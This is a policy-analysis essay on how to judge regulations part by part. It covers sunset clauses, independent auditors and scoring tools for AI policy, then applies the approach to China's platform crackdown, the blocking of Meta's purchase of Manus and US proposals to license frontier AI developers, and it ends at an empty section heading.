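A positive expected value shows only that a rule is better than nothing. The assessor should compare the rule with the best alternative that a legislature could realistically pass and an agency could run. Suppose a milder rule would be worth 20 no matter how officials applied it. The original rule is now the better choice only if its chance of fair application is at least 43%, and the amended rule only if its chance is at least 27%.

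Judging a rule against a perfect one is a mistake, because every real rule would fail. It is also a mistake to treat having no rule as neutral, because that serves somebody's interests too, such as those of Andreessen Horowitz and other investors in AI start-ups. Rejecting a rule may also leave officials with discretion. The US government used existing export-control powers to force Fable 5 off the market, and rejecting a new law on AI releases would leave those powers in place.

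Political deals also limit what can pass. Suppose a protective duty does 60 units of good and an exemption for incumbents does 25 units of harm, but the bill can't pass without the exemption. The bill still does 35 units of net good. An assessor can support it and openly describe the harm the exemption does, which may help someone remove it later.

### Five verdicts

| Verdict | When it fits | Example |
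|---|---|---|
| **Accept** | No achievable alternative is clearly better | Rear-view cameras in new cars |
| **Amend** | The provision is useful, and a change would reduce the burden or the misuse | The EU's compute threshold, which now covers models well behind the frontier |
| **Separate** | Good provisions would work without the bad ones | China's recommendation rules: keep the courier protections and drop the duty to spread "positive energy" |
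| **Replace** | The hazard is real, but the provision is the wrong tool | The 1977 requirement for scrubbers at every new coal plant, where a limit on emissions could do the job |
| **Reject** | The provision protects almost nobody, and there is little to repair | North Carolina's ban on state apple grades |

Weak capture, in which industry has distorted a rule but the public still gains from it, usually calls for an amendment. Strong capture calls for replacement or rejection. A provision that is to be replaced should normally stay in force until the new one is ready, since the hazard remains.

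### Amendments that reduce misuse

Five amendments are especially useful. Each makes fair application more likely or limits the damage from unfair application, but the evidence for them varies.

When tests are published, companies know in advance what they must do, and outsiders can more easily notice when officials treat two similar companies differently. But companies can also prepare for the test and neglect the hazard. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise the official American emissions test. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which came to light after researchers measured the exhaust during ordinary driving. A good compromise is to publish the standard and the pass mark but keep some test questions secret. China's AI standard has public pass marks but lets each company write its own questions.

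Appeals make officials defend their decisions to someone independent. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the California case brought internal records to light, but the full ruling came almost six months after the designation. An earlier order had paused the ban. Without such an order, a small company could go out of business before it won. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors who wanted to ban a film to go to court themselves, and required a prompt decision. A law on AI releases could put the same duty on the regulator.

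**Expiry dates**, or sunset clauses, end a rule unless lawmakers renew it, which limits how long misuse can last. If the loss of 40 in the example built up evenly over ten years, an expiry after three would cut it to 12 and the break-even chance to 11%. This assumes that lawmakers would renew a rule that officials had applied fairly. Bills with expiry dates may also be more likely to become law, according to earlier work cited in *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022).

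Researchers have studied expiry dates more than the other amendments, mostly to see whether they save money or reduce regulation. Pew Charitable Trusts' *How States Can Set Effective Sunset Dates for Tax Incentives* (2020) describes Oregon, where most tax credits expire every six years. After a study of 18 credits in 2011, legislators let some little-used ones lapse and redesigned others. The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) attributes $1.1 billion in savings since 1985 to regular reviews of Texas state agencies, or $17 for every dollar spent on the reviews.

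Broader studies of sunset provisions disagree. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of State Regulatory Review* compared all fifty American states and found that these provisions were the most effective way to reduce the level of regulation. A survey of international experience by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung found that they had only limited effects on regulatory burdens, and noted that existing rules have influential supporters.

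The largest claims come from a 2025 study by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt. According to Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, from the Archbridge Institute, states with such laws had about 27% higher GDP per person within ten years of adopting them, with the gains tapering off after about five. That is far too large to be a plausible effect of reviewing agencies. Quandt reports that the estimate shrinks under stricter comparisons and that the largest results come from a subset of states. A more believable lesson from the study is that sunset laws need a real threat of expiry to work. In Tennessee, the clearest success in the Cicero Institute's *Do Sunset Laws Actually Work?*, new administrative rules lapse within a year unless the legislature renews them. Both institutes campaign for less regulation.

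None of these studies measures safety, and a useful safety rule can expire as easily as a useless one. In July 2023 the US programme that protected chemical plants from terrorists expired. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator blocked quick passage, and the government lost its power to inspect the plants. Expiry dates also help a rule's opponents, since blocking a renewal is easier than winning a repeal. The Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes legislatures using reviews as a bargaining tool against governors. For a safety rule, it is therefore better to put the expiry date on officials' discretionary powers and on exemptions for incumbents, and to leave the basic duty permanent.

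Thresholds that update stop a rule for the largest companies from gradually covering small ones, and they work best if the update is automatic. American companies must notify the government of large mergers, and since 2005 the size that triggers this duty has followed the size of the economy. It rose from $50 million to $126.4 million by 2025, with small falls in 2010 and 2021. The threshold for cash transactions that American banks must report stayed at $10,000 for more than half a century, although $10,000 in the early 1970s was worth over $70,000 in today's money. So far, the EU's compute threshold doesn't update automatically either, because the Commission has to decide on each change. An automatic formula for AI would be harder to write than one for mergers, since training compute doesn't track danger as closely as prices track inflation.

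The best experimental evidence is for **using evaluators who aren't paid by those they judge**. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particles in their smoke, but independent checks found that 59% did. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors.

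Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging whether an AI model is dangerous. Besides independent pay, AI evaluators need access to the model and the right to publish their evidence, which METR did not have in its October 2026 review of Anthropic.

### Scoring instruments for AI policy

Two instruments from 2026 offer a more systematic way to compare AI policies, but neither measures motive.

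In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), Carvão, Adler and colleagues score how strongly a text emphasises each of five goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Their software splits a document into 200-word passages and measures how close each is in meaning to 31 descriptions, such as "Third-Party Audits & Compliance". They built the instrument with 91 policies and interviews with 24 experts, then tried it on 883 more documents.

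The instrument is good at showing that a text has more than one subject. The 20 policies that the researchers chose as models of *safety* policy averaged slightly higher on national security (54.7) than on safety (53.3). Part of this overlap is an artefact, because both goals include cybersecurity and the method tends to push scores towards the middle.

The researchers gave the same task to commercial chatbots, and some detected little beyond the headline goal. Grok scored the EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, 100 for antitrust and 0 for industrial policy, while the researchers' instrument scored it 50 and 39. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a bill has a second aim may therefore get a falsely reassuring answer.

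A high score for industrial policy is weak evidence of motive. Carvão and colleagues warn that the instrument doesn't distinguish between passages that promote, restrict or exempt something, so a ban on subsidies could score like a subsidy. It also misses any aim that the drafters kept out of the text. Several experts they interviewed warned that a policy's real effect depends on enforcement and funding, and one suggested adding a line about enforcement to every part of the scoring.

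*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) assesses a country's whole set of AI policies on 25 criteria, which it divides into smaller questions and marks from 1 to 5. Evaluators must cite the provision behind every mark. They must also report results by category, so that generous support for industry can't hide weak safety rules. Some questions cover the safeguards above, including independent reviewers, appeals and a process for updating the policy.

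This instrument assesses what governments have written down. Prabhakar and colleagues say that it doesn't estimate enforcement or outcomes, and none of its 25 criteria is about motive. They have yet to apply all 25 to a complete national portfolio, so nobody knows whether different evaluators would agree. In one of their examples, the EU's AI Act would get a 5 for legal force and Singapore's voluntary guidance a 2. Those scores are accurate descriptions, but officials can do much more damage with a binding power than with guidance, so a high score for legal force is also a reason to look harder at who will use that power.

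| | Carvão and colleagues | Prabhakar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **What it scores** | Emphasis on five goals | Detail and readiness of written policy |
| **Who scores** | Software | Human evaluators |
| **Does it show a second aim?** | Only if the text discusses it | No |
| **Does it cover enforcement?** | No | Powers and resources on paper |
| **Best use in an assessment** | Finding provisions that need a closer look | Checking whether safeguards exist |

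An assessor using either instrument could add two columns, one for how much discretion each provision gives officials and one for how those officials have used similar powers before.

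## China's platform crackdown, judged part by part

From late 2020 to early 2022, Chinese regulators acted against many of the country's largest private companies. They stopped what would have been the biggest share sale in history, fined the online retailer Alibaba, pulled a ride-hailing app from app stores, banned most commercial tutoring and limited children's gaming. Several agencies took these actions and gave different reasons for them, so each action needs its own assessment. The usual name, "the tech crackdown", makes them sound like one policy with one motive.

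### What the regulators did

The crackdown began with Ant Group, a financial technology company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma. Ant ran the payment app Alipay, which had about a billion users, and arranged loans for them. It planned to raise $34 billion by selling shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong, more than Saudi Aramco's 2019 record of $29.4 billion. On 24 October 2020 Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech for worrying too much about risk. On 2 November four agencies summoned him and other Ant executives to a meeting. The next day, two days before trading was due to begin, the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing.

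A week later the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) published draft antitrust guidelines for platforms, companies such as Alibaba that connect buyers with sellers. The final version took effect on 7 February 2021. It covered exclusive deals, unfair price differences, platforms that favour their own products, and aggressive acquisitions. In April SAMR fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for making merchants choose between its site and its rivals'. In October it fined the food delivery company Meituan 3.4 billion yuan for similar conduct.

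Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, raised $4.4 billion in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the CAC, the internet regulator, opened a security review, and on 4 July it ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. It fined the company 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, in July 2022.

On 24 July 2021 the government barred companies that tutored children in school subjects from making a profit, raising foreign capital, or teaching those subjects at weekends and in holidays. From 1 September, gaming companies could let under-18s play only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. A November 2019 rule had allowed them 90 minutes a day and three hours on holidays.

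The easing began in March 2022, when Vice Premier Liu He promised more predictable regulation and a quick end to the campaign against the platforms. Regulators resumed approving new games in April, and Didi's app returned to app stores in January 2023. That month Ant announced changes that cut Ma's share of its votes from about 50% to 6%. Regulators fined Ant 7.1 billion yuan in July 2023, and many investors took this as the end of the matter. In February 2025 Ma attended Xi Jinping's meeting with leading entrepreneurs.

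### Five explanations

The simplest explanation for the crackdown is that the markets were badly run and consumers and merchants had little protection. Angela Zhang, the law professor who criticised China's generative AI rules, largely accepts this. In *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, an interview published in The Strategist, she says that regulators should have stepped in much earlier but let Alibaba and Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, buy other companies for more than a decade with little oversight. One reason was that many platforms used a "variable interest entity", a set of contracts that lets foreigners invest in industries where China restricts foreign ownership. Nobody was sure these contracts were legally valid, so officials avoided reviewing mergers that involved them. This explanation fits the Alibaba fine well, but it does not explain why regulators who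 had waited so long moved within weeks of Ma's speech.

Some officials were also worried about financial and data risks. By mid-2020 Ant had arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books. It earned fees on the loans while banks took most of the losses from defaults, so it had a reason to lend too freely. In Hendrix's *How China Regulates Tech* (2024), Zhang adds that Ant presented itself as a technology company to avoid the requirements for financial firms. This also helped it reach a valuation of about $320 billion, higher than JPMorgan Chase's. In Didi's case, a US law passed in December 2020 threatened to expel Chinese companies from US exchanges if their auditors refused inspection, and Beijing had reason to worry about what the auditors' files might contain.

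A third explanation is that the government wanted to reduce inequality. Xi had begun to promote "common prosperity", a slogan for narrowing the gap between rich and poor, and Zhang thinks this aim connects policies that otherwise look random. Tutoring was expensive, and officials hoped that cheaper child-rearing would raise the birth rate. The inequality explanation is much weaker for Didi.

Other observers think the party wanted to reassert control over private companies before its 2022 congress. The Wall Street Journal, citing Chinese officials, reported that Xi personally decided to stop Ant's listing after Ma's speech, though some accounts treat this as rumour. From December 2020, party leaders spoke of curbing the "disorderly expansion of capital", a phrase vague enough to cover almost any successful company. Zhang sees some politics in the campaign but thinks most of it came from real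 regulatory worries, because Beijing had no clear reason to ruin one of its own champions.

The last explanation is that the government wanted investors to move money from shopping and entertainment apps to "hard tech", such as computer chips and advanced manufacturing. The money did move, but this is weak evidence of a plan, because investors would have left the platforms whatever the government's aim. Zhang argued in 2024 that the campaign had widened the gap with the United States, because Alibaba and Tencent had lost so much value while American companies boomed. Chinese AI developers, including Alibaba, have since become strong competitors, so the lasting damage may be smaller than it seemed then.

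Regulators probably wanted to change Ant's business because they were concerned about lending, but concern about control probably better explains why they stopped the listing when they did.

### Hierarchy, volatility and fragility

Zhang's book *High Wire* (2024) offers a model of how Chinese regulation works, whatever officials want from it in a particular case. The model has three parts:

- **Hierarchy.** Regulators answer to the top leadership, not to courts or voters. When the leaders favour an industry or send unclear signals, regulators do very little. When the leaders signal that they want action, regulators compete to show loyalty and do too much.
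- **Volatility.** Policy therefore swings between neglect and harsh enforcement. Bad news travels slowly up the hierarchy and gets distorted on the way, so leaders notice the damage late and then reverse course suddenly.
- **Fragility.** Investors stop trusting the rules, and even a well-meant policy can do a lot of harm.

The Alibaba case shows how the parts connect. On Christmas Eve 2020 SAMR announced its investigation in a single sentence on its website, which Zhang says it had never done before. The company's shares fell more than 13% on the next trading day, a loss of over $100 billion, or about 36 times the eventual fine. When the fine came, the shares rose 7% because investors were relieved that it was no worse. Zhang believes the regulator damaged Alibaba's reputation on purpose.

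Yeo, reviewing *High Wire* in Pacific Affairs, describes the model as a loop in which the party uses the loss of confidence to justify intervening again. Yeo finds this persuasive but questions other parts of the book. For example, Zhang describes the CAC as short of capacity but also as one of the country's most politically powerful regulators. Yeo also doubts that platforms become more democratic by running systems to settle disputes among users, since the companies seem to have built these systems mainly to protect themselves from the state.

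The model explains a lot, including China's sudden end to its COVID restrictions, which Zhang cites as a parallel, but it doesn't predict when policy will swing. A long period of lax regulation and a sudden crackdown both fit it. Several years of steady, moderate enforcement would be evidence against it.

The model is useful for judging a rule mainly because it helps forecast enforcement. Chinese officials may suddenly impose heavy penalties for breaching a duty they have ignored for years, so an assessor shouldn't treat an unenforced duty as harmless.

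The government also gained influence that doesn't depend on enforcing any rule. State-backed funds or companies took *golden shares*, which are small stakes with unusual powers, in important subsidiaries of the platforms. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of a main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and got the right to appoint one of its three directors. A fund linked to the CAC took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in early 2023. Zhang says these shares give the government more control over content moderation and other business decisions. They are much better evidence than the antitrust fines that the government wanted control, because a regulator doesn't need a seat on the board to stop a company from mistreating merchants.

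### Did the antitrust guidelines help new companies?

Governments often say that restraining large platforms will make room for new firms. Rong, Sokol and colleagues tested this in *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, using data on new companies and venture investment in 168 Chinese industries from 2020 to 2022. Their difference-in-differences design compares the 41 industries where Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, JD, Meituan and Didi had a large presence before the guidelines with the other 127.

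After the guidelines, the exposed industries had 22.66% fewer investments a month and 17.37% fewer new firms, relative to the others. Most of the fall in investment was in early-stage funding, which pays for a company's first experiments. The new firms were also less likely to have businesses resembling those of the large platforms.

Rong and colleagues think that uncertainty was the main cause. A founder who wanted to build a shopping app couldn't tell which ways of growing would still be legal in three years. Another likely cause is that the platforms fund and buy start-ups, and the guidelines made acquisitions riskier.

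The study is good evidence that the guidelines didn't produce a wave of new competitors. The exact size of the fall is less certain.

First, the guidelines were one of many shocks to the same industries. The Ant suspension came three months earlier, and the Didi review, the tutoring ban and a strict new privacy law all followed within nine months of the guidelines. The method compares exposed industries with unexposed ones, so it can't separate the effect of the guidelines from the effects of these other events. The 22.66% is probably closer to an estimate of the whole crackdown's effect.

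The starting year, 2020, was also unusual. The pandemic pushed shopping, entertainment and work online, and investors invested heavily in companies that provided these services. Part of the later fall may have come from the end of that boom.

Money may also have moved between the two groups. Suppose each group gets 100 deals a month and investors shift ten of them from shopping apps to chip companies. The exposed group now has 90 deals and the comparison group 110, which looks like an 18% fall relative to the comparison group, although the total hasn't changed. Rong and colleagues found no sign that investors had moved their money abroad, but Zhang's account of a shift to hard tech suggests that they moved some of it between sectors within China.

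The study's data stop in 2022, just as the easing began. *Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship*, the full version of the study in the journal Management Science, warns governments about unintended consequences. That warning is fair for the first two years, but the benefits of antitrust policy may take longer to appear, since a merchant has to leave a dominant site before a new rival can grow.

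The study also doesn't measure whether merchants or shoppers were better off, though helping them was the direct purpose of the ban on forced exclusivity. A merchant who can sell on two sites reaches more customers and can move if one of them raises its fees. Some evidence suggests this kind of gain. SAMR announced in August 2024, after three years of supervision, that Alibaba had stopped forcing merchants to choose. A month later Alibaba's main shopping site began accepting WeChat payments, after years in which the two companies had blocked each other's services. The shopping company Pinduoduo briefly passed Alibaba in market value in late 2023.

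Zhang says that the crackdown seems to have "entrenched the dominance of incumbents", and the figures on new firms support this. But competition among the large companies has increased. Pinduoduo was growing quickly before the fine, so the guidelines can't explain all of its growth. It also had hundreds of millions of customers by then, so it wasn't really a new entrant.

### Did the limits on gaming reduce gaming?

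The largest study of China's gaming limits found no sign that they worked. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (2023), Zendle, Flick and colleagues compared the 11 weeks before the limits took effect in November 2019 with the 11 weeks after. Their data, about seven billion hours of play from 2.4 billion player profiles, came from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games.

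The researchers counted play as heavy if someone played more than four hours a day on six days of a week. On average, 0.77% of profiles did so before the limits and 0.88% afterwards. That is an *odds ratio* of 1.14, meaning the ratio of heavy players to others rose by 14%. Before seeing the data, they had decided to treat only an odds ratio of 2 or more as important, so they did not conclude that the limits had backfired.

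Several checks gave no evidence that the limits reduced heavy play. Heavy play rose more in Belgium, Sweden and Russia over the same weeks, so the increase in China was not unusual. A comparison with neighbouring East Asian countries showed no significant effect. The researchers also followed 10,000 individual players and found that they were no less likely to play heavily after the limits.

This result bears only indirectly on the crackdown, because the main analysis covers the 2019 limits. At reviewers' request, Zendle and colleagues repeated the analysis for the much stricter limits of September 2021. Heavy play again rose, from 0.44% to 0.59% of profiles, and average play rose from 1.29 to 1.51 hours a week. The weeks before September 2021 were largely summer holidays, when children have more time to play, so one would expect play to fall afterwards even without a new rule. Something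 other than children's behaviour was therefore probably driving these numbers.

Adults' play is the most likely thing to have hidden any effect on children, because Unity's data don't include players' ages. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of the time people spent on its Chinese games in September 2020. If the share was similar in Unity's data and every child in China had stopped playing on 1 November 2019, total play would have fallen by only about 6%. Average play rose by 7%, from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. An ordinary change in how much adults play could therefore have hidden even a complete success. The definition of heavy play could also have hidden an effect, since a child who cut down from three hours a day to the legal limit would not have counted as a heavy player before or after.

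Unity's customers also include many small developers, which are harder for officials to police than Tencent. If children moved from Tencent's games to small ones that never checked their age, play in this dataset would rise even if children played less overall. Zendle and colleagues mention this possibility but warn against relying on it because the increase was small. They still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy didn't work.

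Evidence about children themselves is more favourable to the limits. In *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 459 rural adolescents, averaging 14 years old, starting in September 2021 and again six and twelve months later.

| | Adolescents | Weekly play, September 2021 | Weekly play, September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scored as addicted to their phones at the start** | 151 | 3.52 hours | 2.63 hours |
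| **Not addicted** | 308 | 2.71 hours | 2.36 hours |

Overall, they played about half an hour less a week, a drop of 18%. Yang and colleagues conclude that the limits had a practically significant effect.

That conclusion is stronger than the survey supports. The first questionnaires went out in the month the new limits took effect, so the survey has no measurements from before the rule. It also had no comparison group outside the rule, and the adolescents were a year older at the end. They reported their own playing time, and a child who knows about a legal limit has a reason to understate it. The addicted group's score on the phone addiction scale fell by more than a quarter, while the other group's rose slightly. Some of this would happen without any policy, because people selected for extreme scores tend to score closer to average when retested.

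The best evidence that the limits reduced minors' gaming comes from Tencent. Minors accounted for 0.7% of time spent on its Chinese games in September 2021, the first month of the stricter rule, down from 6.4% a year earlier. Tencent wanted to show that it was complying, and it counts a child who plays on a grandparent's account as an adult, but the drop is so large that some of it is very likely real. National figures that Yang and colleagues cite also suggest that minors played less. The share playing less than three hours a week rose from 68% in 2021 to 75% in 2022.

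Yang and colleagues describe children who got around the rule by registering with a parent's identity card, tricking relatives into passing a face scan, or using borrowed or bought accounts. They also note that minors tend to turn to short videos when they can't play games. So the limits probably reduced play on the big companies' games a lot and total screen time much less.

It is unclear whether this made children healthier. The World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder, but researchers disagree about whether long hours of play cause harm or are a symptom of other troubles. In Yang and colleagues' survey, the addicted group's social anxiety score barely changed, from 20.36 to 19.97.

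### The evidence on lending, data and tutoring

Researchers have measured less about the other actions, so the assessment depends more on how each one was supposed to prevent harm.

The useful part of the crackdown on Ant was a new lending rule, which required companies like Ant to fund at least 30% of any loan they made jointly with a bank. A lender that bears 30% of the losses will choose borrowers more carefully than one that bears 2%. Regulators also made Ant move its consumer loans to a licensed company that has to hold capital against them. Both steps plausibly reduce the risk of a debt crisis, though nobody can show that a crisis would otherwise have happened.

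The suspension of the listing is harder to defend. The securities regulator had approved it less than two weeks earlier, when Ant's lending was already public knowledge. But officials published a draft of the lending rule on the day they summoned Ma, which suggests that they had been working on it before his speech. The test from *Mt. Healthy*, the American case on mixed motives, is whether they would have done the same if he had kept quiet. They would probably still have adopted the lending rule, but they might well have delayed the listing earlier and more calmly, or told investors about the rule and let the share price fall.

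The CAC said that Didi had illegally collected 107 million items of passengers' facial recognition data and stored the identity numbers of about 58 million drivers in plain text. These are serious failures, and a fine is a sensible response. Removing the app from stores suited them poorly, because people who already had the app could still use it, so the order protected nobody whose data Didi was already handling. The timing also points to another aim. In the same week the CAC opened reviews of a trucking service and a recruitment site that, like Didi, had just listed in New York. It later required any platform with more than a million users to pass a security review before listing abroad. That may protect sensitive data from foreign governments, but the CAC never published its evidence that Didi had endangered national security.

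The tutoring ban was the most destructive action. The education ministry reported that the number of tutoring centres teaching school subjects fell from about 124,000 to fewer than 5,000. Companies had misled parents, and in the spring of 2021 regulators fined 15 of them for false advertising and deceptive prices. Officials had therefore started using a milder remedy only weeks before the ban. Parents bought tutoring because entrance exams decide which schools their children can attend, and the ban didn't change the exams. An underground market soon appeared, with tutors advertising under other names. It probably favours families who can pay for private lessons, although the policy was meant to reduce inequality.

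The ban on foreign capital in tutoring makes no sense as protection for children, because a child's workload doesn't depend on the nationality of the tutoring company's shareholders. American firms including Sequoia, Tiger Global and Warburg Pincus had invested in the industry. But the same policy limited homework and required schools to provide after-school care, which could help families without closing any tutoring companies.

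### A verdict on each part

| Action | Stated hazard | Signs of another purpose | Measured protection | Side effects | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lending rules for Ant** | Reckless lending | Few | None measured, but the mechanism is sound | Less credit for some borrowers | **Accept** |
| **Suspension of Ant's listing** | Investors buying shares before new rules | Came ten days after Ma's speech | None | Investors lost trust across the industry | **Reject** |
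| **Antitrust guidelines and fines** | Platforms abusing merchants and shoppers | A surprise announcement that hurt Alibaba more than its fine | Alibaba stopped forcing merchants to choose; no rise in new firms | 17% fewer new firms in exposed industries, partly from other causes | **Amend:** keep the ban on forced exclusivity and say which investments are safe |
| **Didi case** | Misuse of personal data; national security | Began two days after a New York listing | Published findings and a fine; the effect on data handling is unknown | The app stayed out of stores for 18 months | **Separate:** keep the data duties and drop removal as a penalty |
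| **Tutoring policy** | Pressure on children and cost to parents | Ban on foreign capital | Fewer centres, but underground tutoring | Mass closures and job losses | **Separate:** keep homework limits and school care; replace the ban with rules on prices and advertising |
| **Gaming limits** | Addiction among minors | Few | Large fall in minors' play at Tencent; none visible across all ages at small developers | Borrowed accounts, more short videos, less choice for parents | **Amend:** let parents relax the limit and publish data by age |
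| **Golden shares** | None that needs a board seat | Influence over content | None | Political control of private companies | **Reject** |

Zhang says the crackdown had "few, if any, positive outcomes". The table supports a slightly more favorable judgment, because merchants can now use more than one site and Ant has to share in the losses on its loans. But officials could have achieved these gains with much less harm. Neither the lending rule nor the ban on forced exclusivity required a surprise announcement or a halted listing, which did much of the damage to investors' confidence.

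The verdict on the gaming limit is the least certain. The limit might deserve to stay as it is if data by age showed that it had improved children's sleep or school results, but it should be repealed if children had merely switched to watching short videos. South Korea repealed a night-time gaming ban for under-16s in 2021, after a decade in which researchers found little effect.

### Antitrust since the easing

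How officials have used these powers since 2022 helps test the forecast in Zhang's model. On 25 July 2026 SAMR penalised Trip.com, China's largest travel booking company, for abusing its position in hotel bookings. It confiscated 1.658 billion yuan in illegal gains and imposed a fine of 3.521 billion, a total of 5.179 billion yuan. According to Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026), the company had used its control over which hotels customers see to push some hotels into exclusive deals and make them offer it the lowest price online. Trip.com also had to return 122 million yuan it had deducted from hotels.

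This case looks more like ordinary law enforcement than the Alibaba case did. Hotels complained in 2025, the investigation opened in January 2026, and the regulator named the practices it objected to. The refund directly protects the hotels, although the state took about 42 yuan for every yuan they got back. Xinhua, a state news agency, presents the case as a success.

The earlier campaign's large fines on other companies evidently didn't deter Trip.com. Global Times' *China's top market regulator fines Trip.com 5.179b yuan for abusing its dominance* (2026) reports SAMR's finding that the abuse began in 2020, so Trip.com kept up much the same conduct through the 2021 guidelines and the fines on Alibaba and Meituan. Regular inspections might have protected hotels years sooner.

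### The block on Meta's purchase of Manus

In December 2025 Meta announced it would buy Manus, whose AI agent carries out tasks such as coding and market research. The price was more than $2 billion. Manus had Chinese founders but had closed its offices in China that July and moved to Singapore. On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced an assessment of the deal, as Digital Policy Alert's *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision* (2026) records. In March, media reported that Beijing had stopped two of the founders from leaving the country, according to The Peninsula's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026).

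On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited Meta's purchase of the AI startup Manus and ordered the companies to undo it. The commission's one-line explanation, quoted in full in Crellin (2026), *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, refers only to "laws and regulations". Meta said it had fully complied with the law.

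The power behind the order dates from the first months of the crackdown. Rules that took effect in January 2021 let officials review foreign investments for risks to national security, and approve them, approve them with conditions, or forbid them. Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, writes that this is probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign takeover in China's AI sector. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, suggests four reasons for it:

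- Manus had developed much of its technology in China, and sending it abroad might have needed an export licence.
- Its systems reportedly relied on large amounts of data connected to China.
- The move to Singapore looked like an attempt to escape Chinese rules.
- The sale would have strengthened an American rival in a technology that China considers strategic.

The first two could be real security hazards, but blocking the deal matches them only loosely. Manus does not build its own AI model and runs on Western ones, so the technology at stake was the system that directs those models. Officials could also have approved the deal on condition that data from China stayed there. They may have considered this and found it unworkable, but nobody can tell from a one-line order. Zhou's last reason, which Zhou calls perhaps the most important, is industrial policy.

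Chinese investors benefited from the order. By August some of Manus's earlier backers had bought it back from Meta for $2 billion, according to Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). The American firm Benchmark, the largest shareholder before Meta bought Manus, did not take part, and Tencent took over its former stake and became the largest shareholder. In October Manus's parent company raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars.

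This is not enough to support a charge of regulatory capture. Tencent gained, but there is no public evidence that it asked for the ban, and the government had its own reasons to keep Manus out of American ownership. The episode shows how far Tencent's position has changed since 2021, when regulators were fining it and restricting its deals.

The United States reviews foreign takeovers in a similar way, and Zhou points out that its officials also have broad discretion. The forced sale of TikTok is a close parallel, since each government treated a popular product's ties to the other country as a danger. But Congress debated the TikTok law in public and the company could challenge it in court, whereas nobody outside the Chinese government knows what evidence officials had about Manus.

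The Manus order has no demonstrated value as a safety measure. It may have succeeded as industrial policy, because a leading AI company is back under mainly Chinese ownership and has plenty of money. But it could backfire if Chinese founders who hope to sell to a foreign buyer start their next companies abroad. China should amend the power so that officials have to publish a reason and an independent body can review it, with secret evidence if necessary.

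Zhang warned in 2024 that a relaxed approach to AI could lead to another crisis and another sudden crackdown, and Yeo asks what would set one off. The Manus order isn't such a crackdown yet, because it restricted who may own a Chinese AI company but placed no new limits on what the company's agents may do.

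## Licensing and outside testing of frontier AI developers, judged part by part

Critics of China's crackdown suspected the state of using safety rules against companies. American proposals to license or test frontier AI developers raise a different suspicion, that companies are using safety rules against each other.

### From licensing developers to licensing evaluators

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that he favoured a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits, and said that new rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source projects. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, opposed a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI.

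Two months later, Anderljung and colleagues set out the idea most fully in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Some of them worked at companies the rules would cover. They argued that a frontier model can have dangerous abilities its developer didn't expect, that safeguards may fail after release, and that copies spread easily. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting so that officials can see what companies are doing, and a way to enforce the standards, which might include licensing. They also warned that a badly designed system could slow innovation and that companies might capture the regulator.

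Some of the main participants have since changed position. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Anthropic moved the other way. In June 2026 Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company had backed only transparency laws while the risks were unclear, because detailed rules might have missed the real dangers. He now wanted frontier models to be tested and audited, as aircraft are, and the government to be able to block unsafe ones.

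The Trump administration had revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety, but in 2026 Trump signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Days later, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ-Roll Call, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft AI law. Illinois had just passed a law requiring outside audits.

The frontier AI part of that draft became a separate bill in July, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It licenses evaluators but not developers. Large developers must file a statement with the Commerce Department and pay a fee before building or running a frontier model, but the Act gives officials no power to refuse the filing. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

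### The charge that licensing protects incumbents

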